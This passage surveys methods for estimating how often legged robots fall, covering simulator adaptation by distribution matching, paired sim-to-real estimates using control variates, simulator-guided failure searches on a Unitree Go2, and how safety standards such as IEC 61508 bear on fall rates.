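Engineers can reduce the sim-to-real gap by adjusting the simulator until it behaves like the robot. Comparing the two moment by moment is difficult for walking, because tiny differences soon put the simulated and real legs at different points in the stride. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) instead compares the overall distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and controller commands, without matching their timing.

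For each quantity, the method sorts the real values and the simulated values and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. This average is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. A search algorithm then adjusts the simulator to make the total distance small. In the hardware experiments, the adjustment was a small neural network for each joint that added a correction to the motor torque. The controller was then trained further in the adjusted simulator.

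The data came from 64 four-second walks of a Unitree Go2 quadruped, a little over four minutes in total. With a spring tied to one rear leg, the original controller missed its intended forward distance by 2 m during a four-second test at 1 m/s. After the adjustment and retraining, it missed by 0.18 m. When the Go2 walked sideways on its hind legs, its worst forward drift fell from 1.2 m to 0.2 m.

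The method failed on the Digit humanoid. The robot always fell when commanded to walk backwards, so the data contained no successful backward walking. The search found no simulator that reproduced the fall, and the retrained controllers failed in the same way as the original.

Dao and Fern explain why adding the falls to the data doesn't help. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, depending on small differences. Training runs end soon after a fall begins, so the controller has little practice in such states, and its erratic commands add to the variation. Two falls that look alike can therefore produce very different readings. The search can also match the data by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason, and a controller retrained in that simulator learns to correct the wrong problem.

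Even a successful match gives no value for η, because a joint error of a thousandth of a degree hardly changes the Wasserstein distance, even if it makes the total variation distance large. A rare fall can also leave the Wasserstein distance almost unchanged, because it contributes so few readings. The data will usually contain no rare falls anyway, since a fall that happens in one walk in 1,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing in 64 walks. Matching can make the simulated robot's ordinary gait more realistic, so it is worth doing before a simulated test, but the test's bound still applies only to the simulator.

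### Correcting simulated estimates with paired runs

Another approach leaves the simulator as it is and measures its error. The tester runs n scenarios on both the physical robot and the simulator, then runs M more in the simulator alone. Let Y_i be 1 if the real robot falls in scenario i and X_i be 1 if the simulated robot falls in the same scenario. With X′_j for the additional simulated runs, the estimate is

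p̂ = (1/n) Σ (Y_i − bX_i) + (b/M) Σ X′_j.

The second term is the simulated fall rate multiplied by b, and the first corrects it using the paired runs. For any b fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, however poor the simulator is. This is the method of control variates, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply to robot testing. With the best choice of b, the variance is

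[1 − ρ²M/(M + n)] × Var(Y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision. A correlation of 0.1 saves 1%.

In one of their driving tests, the correlation was above 0.99, and 138 paired runs gave the same precision as 807 real runs. They also measured how closely a quadruped with a learned controller followed velocity commands, using 200 paired two-second runs and 400 simulated ones. The correlation there was only 0.07, so using the simulator saved almost no real runs.

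They then used 50 of the pairs to learn a function that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and by their formula 145 paired runs would match 200 real ones. Including the 50 runs used to learn the function brings the total to 195, so the saving was small. The measured variance fell by only about 6%. The saving would be larger if the function could be learned from older data.

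In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use a related method, prediction-powered inference. Their estimate sets b to 1, and their confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials. They tested it on a robot arm picking up household objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. With 60 paired objects, 700 additional simulated ones and a correlation of 0.72, the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, equivalent to saving about a quarter of the hardware trials. For a second controller with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was about a fifth. When they left out that controller's hardest starting position, both the correlation and the saving dropped to about zero.

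They also warn that control-variate intervals can miss the true value too often when they rely on a variance estimated from a few trials. When one simulation was used in place of reality, adding more simulated runs could make these intervals less reliable.

This problem is severe for rare falls. If neither robot falls in 100 paired runs, every measured correction is zero, and the estimate depends on the simulator alone. The estimated uncertainty is then tiny, although a physical robot that falls less than once in 1,000 runs would probably not fall in 100 trials.

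A valid upper bound has to allow for falls that the simulator misses:

p_real ≤ P(simulated robot falls) + P(real robot falls when the simulated one doesn't).

Simulation can make the first term as precise as the tester likes, but only hardware trials can bound the second. If the robot never falls on hardware but not in simulation in 100 paired trials, the 95% upper bound on the second term is 3.0%. This is the same bound that 100 hardware trials without a fall would give with no simulator. No method can do better without assumptions about the simulator's errors, because 100 trials will often include no example of a fall that happens in 2% of real rollouts and never in simulation.

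Paired runs can help estimate the rate of falls that are common enough to observe. Suppose the simulated and real robots each fall in one rollout in 1,000, and half of the real falls happen in scenarios where the simulated robot also falls. The correlation is then about 0.5, and unlimited simulation reduces the number of hardware trials needed by a quarter. Estimating the real fall rate with a relative error of 10% would still take about 75,000 hardware trials.

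### Letting the simulator choose the hardware tests

Simulated runs can also show where to look for failures. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, describe a search that uses a cheap system, the proxy, to choose tests for an expensive one, the target. It starts with a few random tests of the target and then repeats these steps:

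1. Train a model on the target results so far.
2. Pick out candidate scenarios unlike those already tested.
3. Predict the result of each candidate by combining the model with nearby proxy results, using the control-variate formula.
4. Keep the candidates with a predicted failure, choose a varied batch and run it on the target.

In the quadruped experiment, the target was a physical Go2 with the manufacturer's controller, and the proxy was a simulation with a different, learned controller. Each scenario was a combination of forward, sideways and turning speeds. The search used 30 hardware tests, of which 10 were random and 20 were chosen in batches of five. A test counted as a failure if the average error in following the command exceeded 0.7.

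About 60% of the new method's tests produced failures, compared with 50% for an earlier search method. With only two repetitions, that difference could be due to chance. About 20% of the new method's tests produced severe failures, with errors of 1.0 or more, compared with none for the earlier method.

Parashar and colleagues don't describe any of these failures as a fall. In the examples they show, the robot walked up to the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. The search found commands that the robot couldn't follow in that space, which is useful to know but has little to do with balance.

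The proxy and target can both be simulations. In the paper's driving-planner experiment, other vehicles followed fixed paths in one simulation and reacted in the other. Both systems in the robot-arm experiment were also simulated. Success in these experiments shows that the search can work despite a difference between two simulators, which may be much smaller than the gap between a simulator and a physical robot.

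The method chooses scenarios because they are likely to fail, so a 60% failure share doesn't measure how often the robot would fail under its nominal distribution. Importance weights can't correct for this, because the search picks its batches by a fixed rule and gives most scenarios no chance of being tested. For a walking robot, it makes sense to run such a search first, fix the falls it finds, and then test the final controller on fresh random scenarios.

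### Safety standards and robots at work

The requirements in ISO's draft standard for robots that must balance actively could still change. The established failure rates in machinery safety apply to protective functions rather than walking, so they don't set a permitted rate of falls. For example, under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, a function in continuous use meets SIL 2 if it fails dangerously between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ times per hour.

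Suppose the same limit applied to falls that could hurt someone. If a robot falls once per 1,000 hours and someone is close enough to be hit 1% of the time, and the two are independent, a dangerous fall happens once per 100,000 hours. That is ten times the upper limit for SIL 2. If people were that close only 0.1% of the time, the rate would drop to the limit. A barrier may therefore be a more practical way to reduce the danger than making the controller ten times more reliable.

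Showing by testing alone that dangerous falls happen at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous fall, or 125 days of continuous walking by 1,000 robots. A modest fleet could demonstrate a rate of at most one fall of any kind per 1,000 hours, which would take 3,000 hours without a fall. Twenty robots working eight hours a day would complete those hours in 19 days. If the fleet had two falls in total during that time, the 95% upper bound would be 2.1 falls per 1,000 hours.

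None of the hardware studies described here reports falls per hour of ordinary work. To produce a useful rate, a deployment would need to record the number of falls, the hours spent walking, and how often a person or a tether prevented a fall. It would also need to record the controller version, because the count has to restart after an update that changes how the robot walks. The rate would apply to the sites where those robots worked, so data from flat warehouse floors would provide little evidence about falls on stairs.
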